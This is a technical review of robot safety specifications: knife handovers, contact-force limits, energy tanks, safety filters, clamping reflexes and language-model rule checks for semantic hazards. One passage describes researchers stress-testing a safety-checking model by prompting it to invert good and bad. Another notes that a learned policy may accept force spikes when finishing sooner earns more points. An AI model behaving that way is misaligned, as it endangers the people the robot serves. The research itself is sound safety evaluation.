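People usually offer the handle when they pass a knife, and the receiver takes it without thinking about the steps, but a robot's specification has to spell them out. The table lists a proposed condition for each step, a sensor that can test it, and a safe action if the test fails. The 3-newton pull comes from an experiment. The other conditions are a starting point for an engineer and do not come from a standard.

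| Phase | Condition | Sensor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Exactly one object fits the request, and somebody has assessed it for handover | Camera, with a fixed slot or tag for each tool | Ask the person, and pick nothing up |
| Gripping | The fingers press on the flat sides of the blade, the whole handle is free, and the knife does not slip in a short test lift | Camera, finger-position sensor | Put the knife down and grip it again |
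| Carrying | The tip points away from people, and nobody is within the separation distance of the blade | Scanner or cameras for people, joint sensors and camera for the blade | Stop and keep hold |
| Offering | The arm is still, and the receiver's hand approaches the handle | Joint sensors, depth camera | Stay still and warn the person |
| Sensing the pull | The pull is steady, at least 3 newtons and away from the gripper, with fingers visible around the handle | Wrist force sensor, camera | Keep hold, then set the knife down once all hands are clear |
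| Releasing | The receiver is carrying the knife's weight before the gripper opens | Wrist force sensor | Keep hold |
| Withdrawing | The blade has left the gripper, and the way back is clear | Camera, joint torque sensors | Stay still until the person moves away |

The benchmark *R2HandoverSim* (2026) uses a similar list of pass-or-fail checks for simulated handovers. The robot must find a collision-free path, deliver the object near the hand, hold it without dropping it, leave the receiver's part of the object clear, and avoid touching the hand. These checks are easy to score, but they stop at delivery, so a robot could pass all of them and then let go of a knife too early. They also don't test which way a blade points.

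### Choosing and gripping

*Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often a robot chooses correctly. In the study, 30 people asked a robot arm for everyday objects, either by name or by use, as in "I want to cut paper". The 16 objects included knives and scissors. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, picked the object and the part the person would want to hold. A second model predicted the pose of the person's hand, and the software then chose a grip.

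The first step was right in 132 of 150 trials. Most of the errors occurred when several objects fitted the request. Such errors are tolerable with cups, but when there are knives on the bench, they are a reason for the robot to ask the person before picking anything up. The robot then completed 110 of the 132 handovers, an overall success rate of 73%. Most of the later failures happened because the robot could not find a workable arm path for the chosen grip, which wastes time but is much less worrying than delivering the wrong object. Whether a particular person should receive a knife at all is a separate question that belongs with the context-dependent hazards.

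*Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) states that the robot should hold a sharp object by the blade so that the person can take the handle. With scissors, the gripper can also hold the blades shut. But a gripper with fingers 2 centimetres wide leaves most of a chef's knife blade exposed, including the tip.

Zhang and colleagues implemented the rule in software that rejects any grip on the region the person will use. The software checks only the point where the gripper's line of approach meets the object's surface. A grip with wide fingers could pass this check and still cover part of the handle, so a specification for knives should test the whole area that the gripper's fingers touch.

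Their rule for keeping the gripper away from the hand is also only a preference. The software gives each possible grip a cost:

A = cos θ − d

Here θ is the angle between the directions in which the gripper and the hand approach, and d is the distance between their centres. The robot picks the grip that gives this formula its lowest value, so it favours grips that keep the hand and the gripper far apart and approaching from opposite sides. But if every grip is bad, it still picks the least bad one. The formula also uses the hand's distance from the gripper, not from the blade. For a knife, the robot needs a minimum distance between blade and hand, and it should refuse the handover if no grip achieves it.

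Participants rated their perceived safety at 6.1 out of 7 with the full system and 4.7 when the researchers switched off the part that kept the gripper away from the hand. Their rating of the robot's competence fell from 5.8 to 5.0 without the rule about which region to grip. These ratings measure how people felt, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how close a blade came to anyone's fingers.

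A free handle is not always enough for a comfortable handover. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) distinguishes methods that make the likely grasp region accessible from methods that consider what the person will do with the object next. It criticises many of the second group for predicting only one way of holding the object. Someone who is left-handed or has stiff fingers may reach for a knife differently. If the robot has planned for only one grip, the person may have to shift their hand towards the blade to get a better hold.

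The robot also has to grip the knife hard enough that it doesn't slide out before the robot releases it. Suppose the knife weighs 0.2 kg and the friction coefficient between the fingers and the steel is 0.2. To hold the knife against its own weight and a sideways pull of 3 newtons, each finger must press with about 9 newtons. If grease on the blade halved the friction, each finger would have to press twice as hard.

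### Carrying and offering

While the arm is moving, the blade counts as part of the robot. An engineer can check the blade's direction with two arrows, one along the knife from handle to tip and one from the tip to the nearest person. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the tip points away. If there are people on all sides, no horizontal direction points away from everyone, so the robot has to point the knife at the floor or wait.

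The speed and separation rule is stricter than the pig-foot data and suits a blade better, because the robot should have stopped before anyone reaches it. The example arm needed a gap of 0.765 metres at 0.5 metres per second. At 0.25 metres per second it needs about half a metre, measured from the blade, because the rule assumes that a person at closer range moves at 2 metres per second instead of 1.6.

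People asked to choose for themselves pick much higher speeds. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, built a kitchen in a laboratory and let 48 people adjust how fast an arm approached them and how close it stopped. The arm carried nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, and held the knife, scissors and carving fork with the handle towards the person. The researchers then fitted straight lines to the choices:

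speed = 73.3 − 0.105 × D centimetres per second

distance = 15.2 + 0.144 × D centimetres

D is a score from 0 to 100 for how dangerous people think an object is in a robot's gripper. The sponge scores 7.4 and the chef's knife 70.8. The formulas give a speed of about 73 centimetres per second and a stopping distance of 16 centimetres for the sponge, compared with 66 centimetres per second and 25 centimetres for the knife. People wanted more caution with the knife, but not much more.

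At 0.66 metres per second, a 5.5 kg arm carries about 1.2 joules, well above the 0.78 joules at which the aluminium corner broke pig skin. The separation rule would require the example arm to be about a metre from the person at that speed. At a gap of 25 centimetres, where the rule uses the faster 2 metres per second for the person's speed, the arm could move at only about 4 centimetres per second. The preferences are biased towards high speeds because participants couldn't choose anything below 44 centimetres per second. Participants also pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the knife, so the study measured comfort during the approach but not during the transfer. A designer can use the formulas to set a speed below the safety limit, but not above it.

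The simplest way to avoid moving the arm slowly towards the person is to have it reach the handover point while the person stands back. The arm then holds the knife still while the person reaches for the handle.

A stationary offer gives up some of the fluency of newer systems. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people to adjust to a moving receiver. Its controller yielded when pushed. These handovers were faster than ones planned for a stationary receiver, and users found them more comfortable. But an arm that follows the receiver's hand keeps a knife's blade moving when fingers are closest to it. A stationary offer is easier to check and probably worth the extra seconds.

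A robot can cut a person even when it isn't moving, if the person reaches for the knife and their hand meets the blade instead of the handle. A hand and forearm with an effective mass of 2 kg, reaching at 1 metre per second, carry 1 joule of kinetic energy. The camera therefore has to track where the hand is going. If it is heading for the blade, the robot should stay still and warn the person, because pulling the knife away could draw the edge across their fingers.

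### Letting go and moving away

Many robots let go of an object when they measure a pull on it. In the user study *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the gripper opened when a sensor in the robot's wrist measured at least 3 newtons (about the weight of 300 grams) along the direction of the handover. Zhang and colleagues also used a force threshold.

The pull force at which the gripper releases the knife is a compromise. If it is too low, a bump or the arm's own vibration can make the robot drop the knife. If it is too high, people tug, and the hand holding the knife can jerk back when the gripper lets go. If the person does not relax, a 2 kg hand and forearm gain about 0.15 metres per second in the first tenth of a second after release under a 3-newton pull, and 1.5 metres per second under a 30-newton pull. Requiring the pull to last for a fraction of a second helps to exclude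 bumps without raising the force threshold.

A pull alone doesn't show that the person is holding the handle. Someone who has grabbed the exposed part of the blade, or whose sleeve has caught on it, may produce the same 3-newton pull. So the robot also needs to see fingers around the handle. If the gripper blocks the camera's view, the robot should treat the check as failed.

The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* also let go if it had not detected a strong enough pull within 10 seconds of asking the person to take the object. That may be reasonable for an ordinary item that someone is about to put on a shelf, but a knife could fall on the person's feet or on the hand reaching for it. If the object is sharp, the robot should put it down on a surface when the time runs out.

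Before the gripper opens fully, the wrist sensor can confirm that the person has taken the object's weight. A 0.2 kg knife pulls down on the wrist with about 2 newtons, and this load falls towards zero as the person lifts. The arm has to be still during this check because any acceleration adds other forces to the reading.

After the release, the person is holding a knife next to a robot arm. A nudge to the elbow at 0.25 metres per second may be well within ISO's limits, yet it could push the blade into the person's other hand. So the robot should return to a no-contact rule until the person has put the knife down or left. It should also retreat the way it came, without swinging sideways past the blade. Oechsner and colleagues found that people kept slightly more distance from an empty open gripper than from one holding a harmless object, and several said the empty gripper looked as if it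 was about to choke them. The researchers suggest closing the gripper when it is empty, which is sensible once its fingers are clear of the person's hand.

### Three rules for sharp objects

A specification could forbid the robot to hold anything sharp. This would prevent every stab and cut from an object in the gripper, and the developer would not need any of the handover checks. But it would also stop a robot at a workbench from holding a screwdriver, and a household robot from emptying a dishwasher with knives in it or clearing up a broken glass. A person would then have to do these jobs and take on some of the risk. The robot would also still have to recognise sharp things to avoid them, including objects that have become sharp, such as a chipped mug.

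Under a second rule, the robot may hold a knife but must set it down on a surface, with the handle outwards, and back off before the person comes to pick it up. This removes the most delicate part of the handover, in which a hand and a blade are close together while the robot interprets a pull. Carrying the knife still needs the same care. The rule takes more time and requires a free surface within reach, which a worker on a ladder may not have. Someone who cannot lean forward from a wheelchair may not be able to pick the knife up. The rule also leaves a knife lying on a table, which is unwise in a home with small children.

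The third rule allows direct handover if all the conditions in the table hold. It serves people the second rule leaves out, but it depends on the robot perceiving correctly. The robot in *Intent-Handover* misidentified the object or the handle in 12% of trials. If a robot with that error rate had a separate check that missed 1% of those errors, and the two failed independently, about one handover in 830 would go ahead with an undetected error. At 20 handovers a day, that is one every six weeks. Most of these errors would not injure anyone, since the person can see the knife too, but the rate is too high for a system with no other safeguard.

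Setting the knife down is the best default for most workplaces and homes, because it needs only sensing that already works fairly well and keeps most of the robot's usefulness. Direct handover makes sense where the person cannot use a surface, provided the robot handles a small set of known tools kept in fixed slots, so that it does not have to guess what it is holding. The screwdriver is an easier case than the knife, because the pig-foot trials at least tested one. An integrator could let the robot hand over a screwdriver slowly, handle first, but have it put every knife down on the bench.

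## Keeping contact within limits while the robot moves

A robot that wipes a person's forearm with a damp sponge touches them for minutes at a time, and the forearm moves during the wiping. The speed limit from the two-mass model covers the moment the sponge meets the skin. After that, the controller has to keep the contact force within its limit by adjusting the motors, often a thousand times a second.

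### Turning a limit into a margin

Pagliarani and colleagues express a force limit as a margin:

ρ = 1 − F ÷ Fmax

The force margin is 1 − F ÷ Fmax, where F is the contact force and Fmax is the highest force permitted for that person and body part. It is 1 when there is no contact, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. The pressure and energy margins use p ÷ pmax and E ÷ Emax in the same way. Because the margins have no units, a controller can compare them and act on the smallest.

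Suppose the robot presses on a forearm with 40 newtons. This is a quarter of the 160 newtons of sustained force that ISO allows there, so the force margin is 0.75. But if the contact is an edge with an area of 0.2 square centimetres, the average pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre. ISO's limit is about 180, so the pressure margin is −0.11 and the robot is breaking the specification.

The first peak of an impact passes before a controller can react, so the robot needs an energy margin before contact, and force and pressure margins during contact.

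For planned actions, Pagliarani and colleagues use a pessimistic forecast of the smallest margin. If the engineer chooses a level of 5%, the real margin may fall below the forecast in at most 5% of validation trials.

### Compliant control

Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving target point:

F = K × (xd − x) + D × (vd − v)

The controller takes the target's position and speed (xd and vd) and the arm's measured position and speed (x and v), and outputs the force F that the motors should produce. K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the strength of the damper.

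To press on a forearm with 10 newtons at a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, the controller places its target 25 millimetres below the skin. If the person raises their arm by 1 centimetre, the force rises to 14 newtons. At ten times the stiffness, the same movement would raise it to 50 newtons.

With constant settings and a good model of the arm's weight and friction, this controller stays stable against any object that does not generate energy. It doesn't limit the force by itself, so a planning error that puts the target 40 centimetres below the skin produces 160 newtons. An engineer can prevent this by capping the distance between the target and the arm at Fmax ÷ K.

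Changing the stiffness during contact is risky too. The imaginary spring stores ½K × (xd − x)², so doubling K from 400 to 800 newtons per metre while the target is 25 millimetres away raises the stored energy from 0.125 to 0.25 joules. The controller adds this energy even if nobody pushes the arm any further.

### Limits on energy and power

A cap on kinetic energy limits how hard the robot's arm can hit. For a blunt impact on a person's forearm, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* uses a cap of 1.3 joules, which a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg reaches at 0.8 metres per second.

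Zanella and colleagues report that a robot's power must be capped as well as its energy, because releasing a permitted amount of energy very quickly can still cause a sudden, dangerous movement. Power is energy per second, or force times speed. Releasing 1.3 joules takes 1.3 watts over a second, but 130 watts over a hundredth of a second. Some impedance controllers lower their stiffness to limit energy and raise their damping to limit power.

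Caps on kinetic energy and power, like speed limits, don't control how hard a stationary arm presses on someone, because an arm that isn't moving has no kinetic energy and delivers no power. Sustained contact still needs a force limit.

*Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) criticises current energy-limiting schemes for changing the motor torque only after the robot has exceeded its energy budget.

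### Energy tanks, and why passivity is not safety

An energy tank is a software variable that tracks how much energy the controller may still deliver to the arm. The software subtracts the energy that each action delivers. When the tank is empty, the software blocks or scales down any action that would need more. The total energy the controller delivers can't exceed the tank's starting level, unless the design also adds energy to the tank when the arm loses it through damping.

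This makes the robot passive, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. A passive robot cannot build up growing oscillations against a person's forearm, even if nobody has measured the forearm's stiffness. The proof holds for any finite amount of energy in the tank, however large.

A passive robot can therefore still be unsafe. Suppose the sponge presses with 10 newtons and the friction coefficient on wet skin is 0.4. Each 20-centimetre stroke then uses 0.8 joules, so a tank holding 1.3 joules runs out during the second stroke. To finish a hundred strokes, the engineer fills the tank with 80 joules. The robot is still passive, but 80 joules could accelerate a 4 kg arm to over 6 metres per second, so the tank no longer limits what the arm could do to a person.

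Zanella and colleagues call the belief that passivity equals safety a common misconception. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* adds an upper limit on kinetic energy for each part of the body. Other designs put a "valve" on the tank to limit how fast energy leaves it. One recent version can cap power and keep enough energy in reserve for the task, but it cannot also set an exact upper limit on energy. Zanella and colleagues note that this makes compliance with ISO/TS 15066 harder to verify.

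### Safety filters

A safety filter takes the command that a planner or learned policy proposes and changes it as little as possible so that a limit holds. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the robot is within its limit and zero at the boundary. The filter solves this problem at each step:

choose the command u closest to the proposed one, such that dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

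The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin, h. The fastest rate at which h may fall shrinks as the robot nears the limit and reaches zero there.

For an energy limit, h is Emax − ½mv². If the effective mass m stays constant and the motors push with force F along the direction of motion, the condition becomes:

F × v ≤ γ × (Emax − ½mv²)

The filter turns the energy limit into a power limit that tightens as the arm speeds up. A 4 kg arm moving at 0.6 metres per second is 0.58 joules below a limit of 1.3 joules. With γ at 10 per second, the motors may deliver 5.8 watts, which is about 9.7 newtons at that speed. If the policy commands 30 newtons, the filter passes on only 9.7. At 0.8 metres per second, it passes on only 0.25.

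The filter guarantees that a robot that starts within the limit stays within it. This guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, the sensors and motors respond quickly enough, and some command satisfies the condition.

The model is least reliable during contact. For a force limit, h is Fmax − F, and the force grows at the stiffness k times the speed of pressing, so the filter requires v ≤ γ × (Fmax − F) ÷ k. If the sponge has a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre and the force is 5 newtons below the limit, the arm may press forward at 25 millimetres per second. But once the sponge is fully compressed, the stiffness is that of the forearm, which ISO puts at 40 newtons per millimetre. At the same speed, the force would then rise by the remaining 5 newtons in 5 milliseconds.

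*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general difficulty. The equations of motion switch abruptly between free movement, impact, sticking and sliding, and a barrier function that works in one of these modes often fails in the next. Motors also change the arm's acceleration before they change the contact force, so the filter has to look further ahead than the simple condition does.

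### Checking for clamping before it happens

The filters above must be given the limit that applies. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, the robot determines this limit in every control cycle. Its software plans one more step of the task followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates everywhere each robot link and human body part could be during that time, assuming people move at up to 1.6 metres per second.

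If a link and a body part could touch, the software checks whether the body part could be clamped. It rules out clamping if the body part cannot reach a table or wall, if the gap between robot and table is wider than the body part, or if the link is moving away from the table. Two hands on top of each other count as one thicker body part. The software then compares the link's kinetic energy with the limit for free or clamped contact, whichever applies. If the plan passes, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

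These are the limits for the forearm, in joules:

| Surface of the robot | Forearm free to move | Forearm clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wedge | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Edge (pointed corner) | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Sheet | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The limits apparently allow a wedge to strike a free forearm with more energy than a blunt surface may. This is because the blunt limit comes from ISO values for pain and minor injury, while the wedge limit comes from cuts in pig skin. A cautious engineer would use 1.3 joules for both.

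The blunt limit is also high for a trapped forearm. In the spring model, 1.3 joules corresponds to about 320 newtons, ISO's limit for a brief impact. Staying within the sustained limit of 160 newtons would mean allowing no more than 0.32 joules. Thumm and colleagues designed the method for the first half-second of contact and rely on a separate reaction to limit the sustained force.

To measure how much work the robot still gets done, they recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then used the 30 recordings to simulate the arm's motion under different safety rules. The table gives the share of planned motion that the arm completed with a blunt tool.

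| Safety rule | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 65% |
| Energy check that treats every contact as clamping | 82% |
| Speed limits from injury data and reflected mass | 83% |
| Energy check that separates free contact from clamping | 93% |

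The 83% figure is for the motion supervisor from *On making robots understand safety*, which Thumm and colleagues ran with their own energy limits and had assume clamping throughout. With sharp tools, it completed 80%. The supervisor also assumes that the person stands still and that the robot knows the point and direction of contact, which is rarely true.

Most of the gain over separation comes from allowing slow contact, and recognising free contact adds about ten percentage points. On a real arm, the full method completed 94% of the motion, compared with 56% for stopping at the last moment.

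Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four surfaces and five body regions. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. In a further test, the arm struck pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kg, which never swung away with more energy than the limit allowed. The pendulum test is weaker evidence because it leaves out the energy absorbed in the collision, some of which would go into a person's tissue.

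The proof also depends on conditions that a care home may not meet. A motion-tracking system has to follow the person with a known maximum error, and the robot needs a map of everything that could trap them. The energy calculation assumes that the person does not actively move into the robot. For the force measurements, the researchers entered the body part's position by hand, so those tests checked the controller but not the robot's perception.

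### When stopping keeps a limb trapped

An emergency stop usually ends with the robot arm's brakes locked. This is the right response when the arm is moving out of control. But if the arm has squeezed a person's forearm by 4 millimetres against a table, the tissue is pushing back with 160 newtons, and locking the brakes keeps the forearm pinned and prevents the person from pushing the arm away.

*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) presents a controller that reacts before the manufacturer's stop does. It can hold the arm in place, let it drift in the direction of the push, retract it in either of two ways, or switch to gravity compensation, in which the motors carry only the arm's weight so that it floats. In all five responses, the robot abandons its task. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, classifies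 a broader range of reflexes, including some that only slow the arm along its path or let it leave the path briefly.

In 30 trials, Škerlj and Haddadin drove a Franka arm into a rigid surface at 0.09 to 0.26 metres per second. The arm switched to gravity compensation when the force passed 15 newtons. This relieved the force in 0.122 seconds on average, but the first peak was still far above 15 newtons.

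Their software switches between controllers in about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 210 milliseconds for the standard version of a widely used robotics framework. The longer delay matters because an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 42 millimetres in that time. An older version of their software took 1.8 milliseconds, and the person would hardly notice the difference between that and 0.01 milliseconds.

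Letting a robot float, with its motors only compensating for gravity, does not always free a trapped limb. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues (2023) tested a robot whose three legs share one platform and can trap an object between their links. Gravity compensation left the object clamped, apparently because of small motor forces that the model did not cancel. Every active response ended the clamping within 110 milliseconds, and retracting the platform was the fastest.

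They also trained a neural network to distinguish clamping from an ordinary collision. It recognised 80% of the clamping cases and 85% of the collisions. Because it misclassified one clamping case in five, the safer design is a retreat that works for both kinds of contact, as theirs did.

### Telling a deliberate touch from a collision

A robot can sense touch through a pressure-sensitive skin or through its joints, by comparing the measured torques with the torques expected from its own motion. A classifier then distinguishes types of contact by how the signal changes over time. A collision typically makes the signal rise steeply, while a guiding hand pushes more slowly and for longer. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) describes earlier work that sorted signals into no contact, intentional contact and incidental contact.

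The same paper cites 81% accuracy for a system that distinguished taps, touches, grabs and slips. *Skin-Machine Interface with Multimodal Contact Motion Classifier* (2025) reports over 95% for 17 kinds of contact with a robot's skin. Like many of the accuracy figures that researchers quote, these don't measure how often a robot mistakes an accident for a deliberate touch. The people in such tests also know that they are supposed to touch the robot.

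Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time, for both accidental and intentional contact, would miss one accident in 20. If 10 of every 1,000 contacts are accidental, it would also raise about 50 false alarms for every 9 or 10 correct ones, and staff would soon want to turn it off.

In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot registers every contact and stops or carries on based only on the estimated force, without judging whether the person meant to touch it. A specification can add what the robot already knows from its task about where to expect contact, on which of its surfaces and in what direction. Any other contact counts as unexpected, whatever the person meant by it. A classifier may then tighten the limits but should never loosen them.

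### A specification for wiping a forearm

The specification below is for an adult with healthy skin whose forearm lies on a cushioned armrest. The robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kg and carries a sponge in a holder without corners. Its range is limited so that it cannot reach the person's head. The numbers are a starting point for testing and do not come from a standard.

| Phase | Rule | If the rule fails |
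|---|---|---|
| Approach | At most 0.32 joules (0.4 m/s) within reach of the person, and 2 cm/s over the last 5 cm | Stop before contact and back away |
| Intended contact | Only the sponge touches, only between wrist and elbow, aiming for 10 newtons and never above 15 | Treat it as unexpected contact |
| Unexpected contact | Any other touch, or more than 15 newtons, ends the wiping | Lift off by 5 cm and wait until the person asks to continue |
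| Clamping | The force must be gone 0.2 seconds after the arm starts to lift off | Keep moving away from the armrest, then float, and lock no brakes while force remains |

The armrest stops the forearm from recoiling downwards, so ISO's wording would class the forearm as clamped from the first touch. The limit on the approach is therefore based on the energy that matches the sustained limit of 160 newtons. The approach speed of 2 centimetres per second is much slower than that requires. At this speed, even bare plastic would produce only about 8 newtons against the forearm. At 5 centimetres per second it would produce 20 newtons, which would trigger the rule for unexpected contact.

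The 10-newton figure comes from Škerlj and Haddadin, whose robot maintained that force while wiping a table, and the 15-newton figure comes from their collision trials. Both are far below ISO's limit because wiping lasts for minutes and happens every day. To prevent chafing, the specification should also cap the number of strokes over the same patch of skin.

A stiffness of 400 newtons per metre is a reasonable compromise. The force reaches 15 newtons when the target is 37.5 millimetres from the sponge, so the controller caps the distance at 37 millimetres. The imaginary spring then stores up to 0.27 joules, which the arm could turn into motion if the person suddenly pulled their forearm away. That is within the 0.32 joules allowed for the approach. A spring half as stiff would tolerate more movement, but it would store 0.56 joules at 15 newtons.

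The time limit for clamping allows for the reflexes described above, which took about 0.12 seconds. The arm retracts before it floats because floating alone failed to free the clamped object in the tests by Mohammad and colleagues. Many arms lock their brakes when the power fails, so the person or a carer needs a way to release the brakes by hand.

In Škerlj and Haddadin's system, a push of more than 10 newtons on the arm after a reflex makes the robot recover and resume its task. This is convenient in a laboratory but would be unsafe here, because a frightened person shoving the arm away would give the same signal. A spoken request or a button would be a better way to tell the robot to resume.

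### Force limits for learned policies

A learned policy can replace the planner that moves the sponge. Developers can train it to respect a force limit by subtracting points whenever it presses too hard. It then learns to slow down before contact, which a filter that responds only to the current force cannot make it do. But the policy may still produce an occasional spike of 60 newtons if finishing sooner earns more points than the spike loses. Training also gives little assurance that the policy will respect the limit on a forearm unlike any it was trained on.

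A run-time filter applies to every command, whatever the policy has learned. Zhang and colleagues note that most learned methods for contact tasks output target positions, forces or stiffnesses and leave the motor torques to a conventional controller, so the filter can sit between the policy and the controller. An instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable" then has to be converted into a numerical limit tied to the right object, and it can be misinterpreted in the conversion.

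The two approaches work best together. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly when the policy keeps proposing unsafe motions. The sponge would then jerk when the force is already highest. Developers can reduce this by training the policy with the limit switched on. Zanella and colleagues describe an agent that trained with an energy tank and learned to complete its task within the energy allowed.

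There is little evidence for vision-language-action models. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models' safety lags because good data on failed and nearly failed contacts are scarce, and because the models still misjudge which force, region or tolerance an instruction refers to. Systems that combine a language model, compliant control and a filter handle unfamiliar situations better, but still have trouble with changes in contact, shape and material.

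In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to April 2026 and found limited evidence for safety mechanisms built into the policy and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact. They do not count completing a task as evidence of safety. The wiping robot, for example, could clean the whole forearm and still bruise it.

For now, the safety claim should rest on the filter, and training should reduce how often the filter intervenes. Kim and colleagues also treat dangers from misunderstood instructions as part of safety, and a force filter does not prevent those.

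### When no safe command is left

Suppose the person rests their free hand on top of the robot's arm while the sponge is on their other forearm. The arm pushes the hand if it moves up and presses on the forearm if it moves down. If both forces already exceed their limits, no command satisfies the filter, so its calculation returns no answer. The same can happen when the motors are too weak to slow the arm in time.

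The software must still send the motors a command. Repeating the last one could make the situation worse, and shutting down may lock the brakes while a limb is trapped. Pagliarani and colleagues ask designers to define a fallback, which therefore has to cover this case.

Thumm and colleagues avoid most such cases by letting the robot take a step only if a braking manoeuvre has already passed the check. But that manoeuvre ends with the robot at rest, which may be dangerous if the robot is pressing on someone. A wiping robot needs a fallback that ends the contact, and before each stroke it should check that its path away from the person is clear.

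If the person blocks the way out after that check, the robot has to choose which limit to break. The specification should rank the body parts in advance and have the robot release the most vulnerable one first. The robot could instead choose the command whose worst margin is least negative, for example −0.2 on the forearm rather than −0.6 on the hand, but equal margins do not mean equal harm. Exceeding the force limit by 20% may leave a forearm sore, while the same excess on a throat could be far more serious.

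## Hazards that depend on what objects are and who is present

A robot arm can keep every force within its limit and still ruin a laptop by carrying a full cup of water over it. The same movement over a sink would be harmless. Because the distances, speeds and forces are the same in both cases, a rule that uses only those quantities must either permit both movements or forbid both. A rule that distinguishes them must account for semantic hazards, which are dangers that depend on what objects are, who is present or what will happen next.

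### What the specification has to describe

Each movement in the table is harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. The blueberry and electricity examples come from Sinha and colleagues.

| Movement | Harmless | Dangerous | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup of water | Over a sink | Over an open laptop | The object below |
| Moving something over a laptop | A dry sponge | A full cup | The object in the gripper |
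| Handing over an uncut blueberry | To an adult | To a one-year-old | The person |
| Carrying water above a laptop | With a shelf in between | With nothing in between | The spatial relation |
| Switching off a building's electricity | During scheduled maintenance | At any other time | The time |

A specification can separate these cases only if it describes object properties, people, spatial relations and time. Some object properties change during a task, such as whether a cup is full or a pan is hot. Some facts about people can't be seen by a camera, such as a peanut allergy, so a robot can avoid serving peanuts to someone who is allergic only if somebody has told it about the allergy.

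Which positions are dangerous depends on the hazard. Water falls, so it mainly endangers a laptop below it, while a hot stove endangers things all around it.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that semantic hazards tend to take longer to cause harm than physical ones. A clamped hand hurts at once, but a blanket left on a heater may catch fire after the robot has left the room. A controller that checks only the present state would not detect the hazard when the robot put the blanket down.

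### Written rules that a language model checks

One approach is to write the rules in ordinary language, in a list researchers call a robot constitution, and have a model check each instruction against them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind generated constitutions from photographs. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous addition to an ordinary scene, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The vision-language model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the harmful ones.

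In one example, the model received an image of a kitchen, a constitution and an instruction to leave the room with the stove still on. It flagged the instruction as a violation of the rule about potential hazards and proposed turning off the stove first. A robot's planner could then work from the corrected instruction.

This check covers only the instruction. "Bring me the cup of water" breaks no sensible rule, even if the arm's shortest path passes over the laptop. To catch that hazard, the model would also have to check the planned movement.

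Sermanet and colleagues measured how often the model's verdict on an instruction matched people's. To imitate a compromised model, they repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
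|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The often-quoted 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. With an ordinary prompt, even the longest constitution added only about four percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the wording of the test, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The rules made much more difference when the model's judgement was unreliable.

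To produce the amendments, a model repeatedly looked for a situation where a rule failed and revised the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a strict reading would rule out life-saving surgery. The revision replaced the absolute ban with a duty to minimise harm. Amending helped some constitutions, but it lowered the average score of the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds.

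Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions partly because people can read and edit them. A hospital could let its robots work near people, while a factory could require its robots to freeze when people are nearby. But a constitution of 298,000 characters is roughly 50,000 words long, and few hospital managers would check one that long for contradictions.

### Constraints that a safety filter enforces

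*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a safety filter that restricts a robot arm's path using the output of a language model, GPT-4o. The robot first builds a labelled 3D map from about 50 to 200 colour and depth images. GPT-4o receives the name of the object in the gripper, the name of one object in the scene and a short description of the scene, but not the images. It then outputs which spatial relations between the two objects would be unsafe.

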